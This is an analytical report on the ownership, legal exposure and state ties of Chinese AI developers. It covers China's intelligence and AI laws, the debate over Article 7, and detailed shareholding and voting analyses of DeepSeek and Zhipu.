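# How closely Chinese AI developers are tied to the state: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot compared

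## How the Chinese state can influence a private AI company

Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own machines. The same companies sell hosted services. Users reach these through the developer's app or interface, and their data goes to the developer's servers. A buyer outside China who is considering either option but distrusts "Chinese AI" must decide whether it matters which company made the model, or whether the Communist Party and the government have much the same influence over all of them.

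The four developers have different backgrounds. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023 and took money from state investors in 2026. Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai abroad. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models.

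Many buyers use two US government lists as a shortcut for judging a company's ties to the Chinese state. The Commerce Department's Entity List covers foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, software or technology. The Pentagon's 1260H list covers "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States and limits defence contracting. The four companies do not all have the same status on these lists, and a listing is a decision by Washington that may or may not reflect what Beijing can do inside the company.

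Party or government bodies can influence a company through shares, Party organisations, contracts and power over its people. These links are called state ties. The obligations and pressures that bind every company in China, whoever owns it, are the common legal exposure. Firm-specific ties are links that one company has and another lacks. How much either matters also depends on how the buyer uses the model. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *DeepSeek* summarises analyses by Theodore Christakis, who concluded that running DeepSeek on one's own machines stops the flow of data to China but does not change what is in the weights, including weak resistance to misuse and a lean towards Party narratives.

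### The laws that bind every company

Foreign critics most often cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which obliges any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require help from organisations and citizens. Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted premises, question people and inspect files, and Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, for which they must pay.

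The law also contains limits, at least on paper. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and safeguard the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to report them if they do. Under Article 28, if someone obstructs intelligence work, the agency can recommend that their employer discipline them, or the police can issue a warning or detain them for up to fifteen days. Obstruction that amounts to a crime is prosecuted. The article sets no fine for companies, so its penalties fall on individuals, such as engineers and managers.

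All of this applies regardless of who owns the company, and even to foreign companies. The US government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned American firms that China's security laws give the authorities wider legal grounds to access data the firms hold in China, and may compel their Chinese employees to assist intelligence work. An American laboratory with an office in Beijing would face some of the same risk there. The latest version of the *Cybersecurity Law* (2026) adds that the Communist Party leads cybersecurity work (Article 3).

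A second set of rules covers security flaws in network products. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), written for a law firm's clients, summarizes the duties. A company that provides network hardware or software must report any vulnerability it learns of to the industry ministry's platform within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the provider has fixed it, unless the ministries have assessed the case, and may not give an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A provider that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the person in charge faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

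Those fines are small for a company of any size. The concern is who receives the reports. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the industry ministry shares its database with the national computer emergency centre, which opens its own database to partner organisations, including the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A flaw that a company reports for repair can therefore reach people who want to exploit it. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2022) went further and reported that the Ministry of State Security does exploit vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

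There is less evidence that the rules have had an effect than that the route exists. Cary and Del Rosso recount that Microsoft, with less than a year of data, called a rise in Chinese groups' attacks using previously unknown flaws a "likely" result of the rules. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) looked for a fall in the number of flaws that Chinese researchers disclose to foreign software makers, and found no significant effect in most of the codebases it covered. Microsoft's products were the possible exception, but nearly all of the drop there came from one security company, Qihoo 360, whose credited reports fell from 691 to 11. The drop came a month after the United States put Qihoo on the Entity List, which explains the timing better than the Chinese rules do.

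In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud arm because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a flaw in Log4j, open-source software used worldwide. Alibaba did not make Log4j, and Duan and Xie read the rules as only encouraging organisations to report flaws in other people's products. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the suspension that in practice the duty to report covers such flaws too. This matters particularly for AI developers, because a laboratory whose model can find flaws in other people's code may accumulate many of them.

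The third set of rules governs what the models may produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that, for example, incites subversion or damages national unity. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the internet regulator. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model, often by further training, and report the matter. Inspectors can ask about the sources, scale and types of the training data. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a test bank of questions it ought to refuse.

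These measures do not cover a model that the developer offers only abroad. However, a company that trains one family of models for both China and other markets has a reason to build compliance in early. How much of it remains in the downloadable weights needs to be tested for each model.

### How far Article 7 compels a company

Scholars and lawyers have argued over Article 7 since it appeared. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read it strongly. He argued that earlier security laws asked citizens and companies to help defend the state against spies, while this one creates a positive duty to help the state gather intelligence, a move his subtitle calls "from defense to offense". He pointed out that the law leaves "intelligence" undefined, that no article authorises a person to refuse, and that the law penalises "obstruction" without distinguishing it from declining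 to help. Some commentators have gone much further. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, described Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The text does not support that reading, because it contains only a conditional duty to assist.

Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale who runs the site China Law Translate, argued for a narrow reading of Article 7 in 2024. He doubts that the drafters meant it to require active collection or sharing of information. He argued that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, because penalties apply only to obstruction, and that the phrase "in accordance with the law" makes it subject to other statutes, such as the one that protects personal information. He took the meaning of "intelligence" from Article 11,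 which concerns conduct that endangers national security and has foreign involvement. That is much narrower than the range of national interests in Article 2, on which Tanner relied.

Tanner noted that the May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those who must assist and that the final text dropped the word, which could be read as a retreat. The final text still covers "organisations", which includes companies, and officials can also approach a company's staff individually as citizens.

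Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, drew public attention to whether Chinese law can compel a private company to help with espionage when it commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and sent it to the US telecoms regulator in 2018. Zhong Lun argued that no statute empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, a hidden way into a network, and that the intelligence law does not bind Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put these claims to other lawyers. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called the backdoor argument "disingenuous" because it leaves open how Huawei must cooperate in other ways. Wang Congwei, of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said that Huawei could not refuse a request for data stored in China. Clifford Chance of London reviewed the opinion and thought its analysis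 sound, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* pointed out that the review carried a disclaimer that it should not be read as a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Zhong Lun had treated the wording of the statutes as a limit on what the state can ask. Donald Clarke of George Washington University rejected that premise, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. He argued that the wording limits the state only if courts will enforce it against the security services, which Chinese courts do not do.

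Despite his doubts about Article 7, Daum accepts that a company would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist, and those who read the article more strongly fear the same thing. The two camps disagree about whether the 2017 law created this power, and the record suggests that it did not. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao's emails, and he received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005, twelve years before Article 7 existed.

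Very little is public about enforcement. Yang reported in 2019 that there was no public example of a company refusing such a request, short of leaving the country, and a partner at a Chinese firm told her that companies in China have no way to contest one in court. The agencies may seldom ask companies for much, or they may ask often and never be refused. The secrecy duty in Article 7 would hide either pattern. The Irish Data Protection Commission did not need to find that an agent had ever made a request when it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data. It drew on TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law and named the intelligence law among those that "materially diverge from EU standards".

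Article 7 is a reason for buyers to be cautious about a hosted service from any of the four developers, but it doesn't help them choose among the four.

### Ties that one company has and another lacks

Shares are the easiest tie to see. A state fund that buys 3% of a company in an ordinary financing round gets 3% of the economic interest and often, through the shareholders' agreement, information rights or a veto over certain decisions. It cannot outvote a founder who holds a majority. A golden share is a small state stake, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto, so its influence does not depend on its size. The best-known example is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where a state-controlled company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to name one of its three directors. The state took its stake in this subsidiary, which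 holds important Chinese licences, rather than in the parent in the Cayman Islands, so the parent's list of shareholders does not show it.

The largest state fund dedicated to buying shares in AI companies is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Nearly all of its capital comes from the third phase of China's national semiconductor fund, whose own backers include the Ministry of Finance and the big state banks. A separate partner manages the money and picks the companies. When the fund invests, it becomes a shareholder with whatever rights it has negotiated, so the terms of the deal are a better guide to its power inside a company than the amount invested. Cities run similar funds, often to keep promising companies from moving away.

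Party organisations are more common than state shares and less well understood by outsiders. A Party organisation is a branch or committee formed by the Communist Party members in a company. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever there are three or more full members, a threshold that almost any Chinese company with a few dozen graduates on staff meets. Article 18 of the Company Law also provides for these organisations and requires companies to give them the conditions they need, such as time and a room. Having a branch therefore does not distinguish one company from another.

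The powers of a Party branch depend on the type of company. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee has a leading role and discusses major business decisions before the board takes them. Under the Party constitution, a branch in a private company communicates the Party's policies to staff, guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, and leads the trade union and youth league. It has no legal power to appoint the chief executive, sign contracts or approve the release of a model. The shareholders, board and managers make those decisions.

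The formal limits can mislead, however, because members must obey Party decisions as individuals and the Party can discipline them. A branch may do little beyond study sessions if its secretary is a junior human resources employee, but if the secretary is also on the management team, the same person handles both Party and company business. The branch's influence therefore depends partly on who the secretary is, what else that person runs, and whether the company's articles of association give the Party organisation a say.

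Government contracts tie a company to the state through revenue. A company that earns most of its income from ministries, police forces or state-owned firms will listen to them even if they own no shares in it, and it may build systems to their specification that it would never have built for the open market. The kind of work matters as much as the amount, since selling a tool to a security agency creates a closer tie than selling a chatbot subscription to a city office. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the Ministry of State Security often uses contractors for its espionage operations. It also reported that the military could mobilise civilian data centres, a power that covers the whole sector and requires no contract.

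Control over staff is the least visible of these ties, and possibly the strongest for a company whose value lies in a few dozen researchers. China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if the departure might harm national security or interests, and new exit rules in 2026 cover AI staff. Employers may hold their staff's passports. Founders sit on advisory bodies and are invited to meet leaders, though the invitations may stop. Officials choose whom to watch and whom to honour, so a company comes under more of this pressure as it becomes more important.

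### Compulsion, influence and shared interest

A company's "state ties" may mean any of three things, and treating evidence for one as proof of another causes a lot of confusion.

The Chinese state can compel a private AI company to do what it would otherwise refuse to do, such as hand over a foreign user's chat logs. This power rests on the security services and on the absence of a court that would stop them. It hardly varies with ownership, so a company with no state shareholder and an inactive Party branch would have as little chance of refusing as one with a ministry represented on its board.

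Without issuing orders, the state can influence a company day to day through a state fund's director on the board, a Party secretary who also holds a management job, or an official who runs the largest customer account. The four companies can differ a great deal in these ties, and shareholder registers, annual reports and procurement notices give some evidence of how much. These records show where the state could exert influence, but rarely show that it did.

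The state can influence a company without any direct channel when their interests align. Dai's *DeepSeek and China's AI Regulatory Landscape* describes AI as a core element of China's national strategy, which the government has promoted with large-scale investment and policy support. A developer that wants cheap computing power, domestic chips and a friendly regulator will often do what Beijing would have asked of it, for its own profit. From outside, this can look just like obedience, but it can end when the company's interests change.

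Those interests do not always match Beijing's. A company that sells abroad needs foreign customers to trust it, and suspicion of the intelligence law loses it business. The Cipher Brief's article argues that the law backfired because the countries that China spies on responded by scrutinising Chinese citizens and companies of every kind. Huawei's 37-page opinion reflects the same conflict, since the company had money at stake in persuading foreigners that it could refuse the state's demands.

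## DeepSeek and its owners

Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with backing from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he co-founded that trades Chinese securities with computer models. The company register, however, listed only two shareholders in DeepSeek's main company. Liang held 1% in his own name, and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 99%. Press accounts before 2026 usually described DeepSeek as a laboratory owned by a hedge fund, which was misleading because High-Flyer provided the money but was not a registered shareholder.

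Liang also controlled the partnership. In April 2026 he subscribed new capital, which raised his direct holding to 34% and reduced the partnership's to 66%. World Journal's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reported that he then held 84.29% of the economic interest and all of the votes. In June, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report that put his holding before the outside investors arrived slightly higher, at nearly 90%.

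A buyer could infer from the hedge-fund label that DeepSeek had no outside shareholders and that the state held no stake. Two state funds, China Investment Corporation and the National Social Security Fund, had nevertheless approached the company about investing by February 2025, according to Euro2day's *H Αlibaba εξετάζει επένδυση στην DeepSeek*, which cited The Information.

Private ownership does not rule out state influence over DeepSeek. High-Flyer trades in markets that Chinese regulators supervise, and China's security laws bind DeepSeek whoever owns it. The US Department of Homeland Security used similar reasoning in July 2026 when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department described DeepSeek as privately owned and based its case on the company's servers in China and the Chinese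 government's legal access to them. A state fund was already a shareholder by then, but the department's argument did not depend on that.

### The first outside investors

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising a little over 50 billion yuan. Liang himself put in about 20 billion. Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging app, put in about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL put in about 5 billion. The e-commerce company JD.com, the games company NetEase and several investment firms also took part.

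Reuters reported that DeepSeek wanted the money for computing capacity and better pay and benefits. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) puts more weight on keeping staff, because researchers had been leaving for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and share options are hard to value at a company without a market price. In either account, DeepSeek did not need the money to survive, which helps explain the terms Liang could set.

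Most investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership bought the shares in DeepSeek. The managing partner of a limited partnership makes the decisions and the other partners share in the gains, so these investors have no vote in DeepSeek. They also agreed not to sell for five years. United Daily News' *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*, which summarised the Wall Street Journal's reporting, added that they receive financial information and priority in later funding rounds, and that DeepSeek checked who was behind each fund that invested.

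Unlike the other investors, the National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Zheng, 2026) puts the purchase at about 980 million yuan (some $150 million). The Information reported that the fund kept its voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard. Reuters could not verify this at the time. The Wall Street Journal's sources confirm the direct purchase, and several Chinese reports confirm that the other investors have no votes. The exemption is less certain, because the Journal's account, as United Daily News relays it, applies the five-year lock-up to all investors.

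The Journal's sources said that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round but scaled its plans down significantly. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes similar speculation about the semiconductor fund behind the AI fund. Neither account explains who decided on the smaller role. Liang may have refused a larger one, the fund may have thought the price was too high, or officials may have thought that a large state holding would hurt DeepSeek abroad.

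Because DeepSeek is private, it has no routine duty to publish any of this. The best evidence on price came from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker listed on a Chinese stock exchange, which had a small interest in one of the investing funds and had to tell its shareholders about it. According to ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026), Korrun disclosed that the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. At that price the national fund's 980 million yuan should have bought 0.28%, which matches the stake that STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, found in the register in July.

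### The second round and the state's share

DeepSeek went back to investors within weeks. It first sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and ended with about 100 billion, according to *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Later Chinese reports put the total at 105.5 billion yuan and the company's valuation at 615.5 billion, including the new money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the round.

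DeepSeek has not announced the amount, but the register supports it. In November a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, appeared there as the owner of 17.265% of DeepSeek, a stake worth about 106 billion yuan at the 615.5 billion yuan valuation. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) converts that valuation to $91.7 billion. United Daily News' *AI造富 DeepSeek梁文鋒身價1.8兆元* gives a slightly lower valuation, 607.8 billion yuan, which would barely change the sums below.

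Hangzhou Chengyan has 31 outside partners. STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) lists each partner's share, so readers can estimate each one's indirect stake in DeepSeek. Tencent and CATL hold the largest shares, with 9.57% of the partnership each. The table shows the partners with clear links to the state and the national fund's separate holding.

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Implied share of DeepSeek | Vote in DeepSeek |
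|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% | No |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% | No |
| Fund linked to China Life, the state insurer | 4.78% | 0.83% | No |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% | No |
| Two vehicles linked to CICC, a state-backed investment bank | 1.91% | 0.33% | No |
| Fund linked to SMIC, the chipmaker | 1.60% | 0.28% | No |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | None (holds shares directly) | About 0.23% | Yes |

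The state-linked partners hold about 26.5% of the partnership. Since the partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, their combined interest in the company is about 4.6%. The money gives nearly the same answer, because 26.5% of 105.5 billion yuan is about 28 billion, or 4.5% of a company worth 615.5 billion. The national fund's direct stake brings the total to about 4.8%. (Its 0.28% shrank to about 0.23% when the company issued new shares, assuming that it bought no more.)

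State investors could therefore have supplied more than a quarter of the round while holding less than 5% of the company. The change from June is still large, because the national fund's 980 million yuan was about 2% of the first round, or about 3% excluding Liang's own contribution.

Both the quarter and the 5% depend on which investors count as the state. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* says only that state capital supplied more than a fifth. CITIC Securities and SMIC are listed companies with many private shareholders, so counting their whole contribution as state money overstates the state's share. The share could also be understated, because some of the private investment firms run funds whose own backers may include city governments or state-owned companies, and the list of partners does not show them. United Daily News also names the memory-chip maker CXMT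 among the new investors. CXMT is not on STAR Market Daily's list of partners, so it may have invested through one of those funds.

The state investors did not get better terms than the others. Before the round closed, one state investor stayed out because its rules forbade it to invest through this kind of structure, STAR Market Daily reported. The newspaper's sources also said that DeepSeek turned down a backer whom several investment firms wanted to bring in, gave investors little information, and left almost no room to negotiate.

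### What the votes can decide

Liang is no longer named among Hangzhou Chengyan's partners, but he owns 99% of its managing partner, a consulting company called Hangzhou Chengce. Chengce now holds only 0.0001% of the partnership's capital, but it still controls the partnership because a managing partner's authority does not depend on how much money it puts in. Chengce is also the managing partner of the partnership that holds the first-round investors' money.

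Liang Wenfeng's economic share of DeepSeek after both rounds is about 67.42%, according to an estimate in IT Home's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). If he still controls Ningbo Cheng'en, as he did in April, he also votes the shares of three partnerships, which brings his share of the votes to more than 99%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for the most serious decisions, such as changing the articles of association or issuing new capital, so Liang can pass those alone.

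China Mobile's interest in DeepSeek is more than five times the size of the national fund's, but of the two only the fund has a vote. That vote is too small to block anything on its own. As a direct shareholder, however, the fund has a legal right to see the company's minutes and accounts, which the partners in Hangzhou Chengyan do not get from their investment.

The national fund's stake would matter much more if it carried a veto, as a golden share may. Such a right would be set out in the articles of association or a shareholders' agreement, and DeepSeek has published neither. In its article on the June round, ciw.news writes that Beijing obtained "the only outside seat", but public reports establish only that the fund has a vote at shareholders' meetings, not a seat on the board. From what is known, the stake is an ordinary small shareholding on better terms than anyone else got, and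 nobody has produced evidence that it is a golden share.

It is still unclear who holds all of DeepSeek's shares. The company's capital rose by 3.471 million yuan in November, of which Hangzhou Chengyan subscribed 3.439 million. Another shareholder must have taken up the rest, about 0.16% of the company, worth roughly a billion yuan at the round's price. That shareholder could be the national fund, adding to its stake, or Liang. On 24 November the company recorded another change of investors and filed new articles of association, according to a later report by IT Home, which does not identify the investors.

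All of these filings concern one company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research. It had only 46 employees on its social insurance record in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), so many of DeepSeek's staff probably work for affiliates. The American removal order names one affiliate, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co. The state took its special stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, so a search for one at DeepSeek would have to include the affiliates too.

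### Leaders, government users and Huawei

The state showed interest in DeepSeek well before it bought shares. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the government's annual work report. Four weeks later Xi Jinping invited him to a symposium on private enterprise, along with other business leaders including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Chinese leaders hold such meetings to show favour and set expectations. An invitation gives Liang access to officials and makes it harder for him to ignore their wishes, but it isn't evidence that they gave him a particular instruction.

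Government bodies began using the models at about the same time. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" that ran on DeepSeek's models and handled tasks such as processing documents. The three state-owned telecoms operators put the models on their cloud platforms that month. Two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom, invested in the second round.

That commercial link may give China Mobile more influence than its 1.32% stake does. STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek wanted investors who could also help its business, and a telecoms operator can offer data centres and millions of customers. The terms of any such deal are not public.

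The Wall Street Journal reported that over the previous year DeepSeek had helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make their products run powerful models better. Chen, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*, writes that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model in the spring of 2026, but not the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. By October DeepSeek and Huawei were developing programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026).

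The partnership serves state policy, because Beijing wants Chinese AI to run on Chinese chips. It also serves DeepSeek, which cannot count on buying the best American chips under US export controls. Because both sides benefit, the partnership is weak evidence of how much the state can make DeepSeek do, but it does show that DeepSeek's plans and Beijing's have become hard to separate in this area, regardless of who holds the voting rights.

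### The American allegations of 2025

In April 2025 the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called DeepSeek a serious threat to US security. The report alleged that the company sent Americans' data to China over infrastructure connected to China Mobile, altered answers to suit the Party, obtained restricted Nvidia chips, and copied American models (a claim that also involves Moonshot). It described DeepSeek and High-Flyer as parts of one system under Liang, with links to a state-connected hardware distributor and to Zhejiang Lab, a government-backed research institute.

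The evidence for the China Mobile claim came from security researchers who decoded part of the website's login page and found code that could send some login information to China Mobile's systems. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that Representatives Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer relied on research of this kind that February when they proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. The researchers did not see any data reach China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. Chinese websites often confirm a user's phone number through the mobile operator, and the code may have had no other purpose. The finding is a good reason to keep sensitive data out of the app, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the Party.

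In June 2025 a senior State Department official, whom Reuters did not name, went further and said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official gave one figure, more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and of organisations linked to the defence industry. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutes and shared user information with the state's surveillance apparatus. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) repeats the charge of military and intelligence support, along with another that DeepSeek tried to use shell companies in South-east Asia to get around the chip controls.

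Reuters could not verify the procurement figure, and the government released no documents with the interview. The allegation about PLA institutes matters most because it concerns DeepSeek's own conduct, but the official named no institute, contract or date. The US government may hold intelligence that it cannot publish. DeepSeek was approved for the Entity List in 2025, which suggests that several departments found the case persuasive, though the Commerce Department never published the approval. Outsiders can still judge the procurement records, many of which are public.

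### Use by the army and work for the army

Reuters reviewed such records in October 2025 and found about a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek's models, compared with one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. A PLA hospital also said it had installed a version of R1 to help its doctors.

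The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's participation. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, change and use the model for any purpose without paying or notifying the company. An army unit can install it on its own machines or hire a contractor to do so, and DeepSeek may never learn of it. A tender that mentions DeepSeek shows what the buyer wanted, but the winning bidder may be a software company that has never dealt with DeepSeek. Even 150 such mentions would show mainly that the models are popular with the PLA, as they are with Chinese hospitals and city offices.

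Something similar happened to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. In 2024, researchers connected to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Hardly anyone took this as evidence that Meta was working for the Chinese army.

Other kinds of record would point to work for the army. The clearest would be an award notice naming DeepSeek or an affiliate as the supplier. A licence to handle classified projects, a model version built to a military specification, DeepSeek engineers posted to a PLA institute, or regular payments from the army would also count. So would the official's remark about "technology services", if someone could document it. There is good public evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek, but the public evidence that DeepSeek works on the PLA's behalf is mostly one unnamed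 official's word.

DeepSeek could help the military without holding a military contract, for example by answering a contractor's technical questions or tuning its software for a chip that the army also buys. The tenders cannot show whether it does. Its work with Huawei may already help in this way, since better tools for Ascend chips benefit every organisation that runs them.

The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models does not in itself affect people outside China who download the weights, because both use the same public file. But if DeepSeek worked for the army, the security services would have a standing relationship with its engineers, which could affect how the company handles its app users' data and builds later models.

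DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing may supply some of the missing evidence. The company has hired CITIC Securities, now also one of its investors, to prepare an offering on Shanghai's STAR Market. The prospectus should list the main shareholders, any special rights they hold, and the largest customers. But Chinese rules allow a company to leave out information that would reveal state secrets, usually because of military contracts.

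## Zhipu and its government investors and customers

A team from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, founded Zhipu in June 2019. The team included the computer scientists Tang Jie and Li Juanzi and the present chairman, Liu Debing. Zhipu develops the GLM (General Language Model) models and has published the weights of many of them, starting with GLM-10B in 2021 and GLM-130B in 2022. In June 2026 it changed its English name from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI Co. That month its new model, GLM-5.2, ranked second on a list of models for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and its market value passed HK$1 trillion (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*).

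Zhipu became the first major Chinese generative AI start-up to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. As a listed company, it has to disclose its main shareholders, directors and revenue, so outsiders can check claims about it against its prospectus and regular reports. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish nothing comparable, and Alibaba's reports cover a group in which AI models are a small part.

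### City and district funds among the shareholders

Zhipu's *章程* (2026), the articles of association it adopted in June, lists the 47 shareholders it had on 31 January 2025. Five are funds named after a city, a district or a public body. The table gives their stakes on that date and an estimate for June 2026, after Zhipu had issued more shares.

| Shareholder | 31 January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
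| Tianjin Haihe Fuxin Youda venture fund | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Zhongguancun Science City growth fund, Beijing | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Social Security Fund vehicle for Zhongguancun, Beijing | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Daxing District industry fund, Beijing | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| **Five funds together** | **11.0%** | **9.0%** |
| **Founders and the vehicles linked to them** | **37.0%** | **29.8%** |

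Zhongguancun is the university and technology quarter of north-west Beijing where Zhipu has its office. The June figures for the founders and the social security vehicle come from share counts Zhipu published. The figures for the other four funds assume the funds neither bought nor sold shares before the listing. They cannot have sold since, because the articles bar holders from transferring pre-listing shares for a year, until January 2027.

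The five funds are a minimum, because the list ends in January 2025. Investors owned by the city of Hangzhou put in over 1 billion yuan that March, and state investors from Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai followed later in the year. Between the date of the list and its stock market listing, Zhipu issued about 40.6 million new shares, which made up 9% of its share capital in June 2026. If state funds had bought all of them, the combined state stake would have been about 18%. The actual stake is therefore between 9% and 18%, not counting any shares that state investors bought in the public offering or on the market.

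Some other shareholders are hard to classify. Huakong Technology Transfer, generally regarded as a vehicle for commercialising Tsinghua's research, held 12% when Zhipu was founded and 3.5% in June 2026. The prospectus calls it an independent third party, but that means independent of Zhipu's directors and main shareholders, and a company tied to a public university may still count as a state investor. A Hubei fund whose name links it to a state-owned telecoms group held 0.6% in January 2025. Most of the remaining investors were private, including Tencent, the food-delivery company Meituan and several venture-capital firms.

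### Who controls the votes

Under Zhipu's articles of association, all shares are ordinary, with equal rights and one vote each, so a government fund has the same vote per share as Tencent or an individual investor in Hong Kong. At DeepSeek, by contrast, the national fund is the only state investor known to have a vote.

The founders still have a much larger stake. Zhipu's filing on its annual meeting, *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), lists the holdings of shareholders who had to abstain on one resolution because they had an interest in it. Tang Jie held 6.0%, and four other founders, including Liu, held about 1.2% between them. Three partnerships held another 22.6%. Liu held nearly all of one of them, Beijing Lianpai, when Zhipu was founded, and the other two hold shares for employees.

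Liu appears to vote the shares of all three partnerships. etnet's *Company Information*, a Hong Kong market-data page, lists a disclosed interest in his name of 91,640,723 unlisted shares, or 20.82% of the company in January. This exactly equals his personal shares plus the three partnerships' unlisted shares. With the partnerships' Hong Kong-listed shares, he would have had nearly 23% of the votes in June. He and the other founders together would have had almost 30%.

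Major decisions at Zhipu also need a two-thirds majority. Holders of 78% of the shares took part in the June meeting. At that turnout, a third of the votes equals about 26% of the company, so the founders can block a major decision if they vote together. The five state funds cannot, because they would have less than 12% of the votes cast. Even a combined state stake of 18% would amount to only about 23% of the votes cast.

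The founders do not have a majority, however. Electing a director takes more than half the votes cast, or about 39% of all shares at the June turnout, and the founders are roughly nine points short of that. The five funds together could just about make up the difference, and so could several private investors. Zhipu's founders therefore have reason to stay on good terms with their larger shareholders, including the cities, whereas Liang Wenfeng needs no one's support at DeepSeek.

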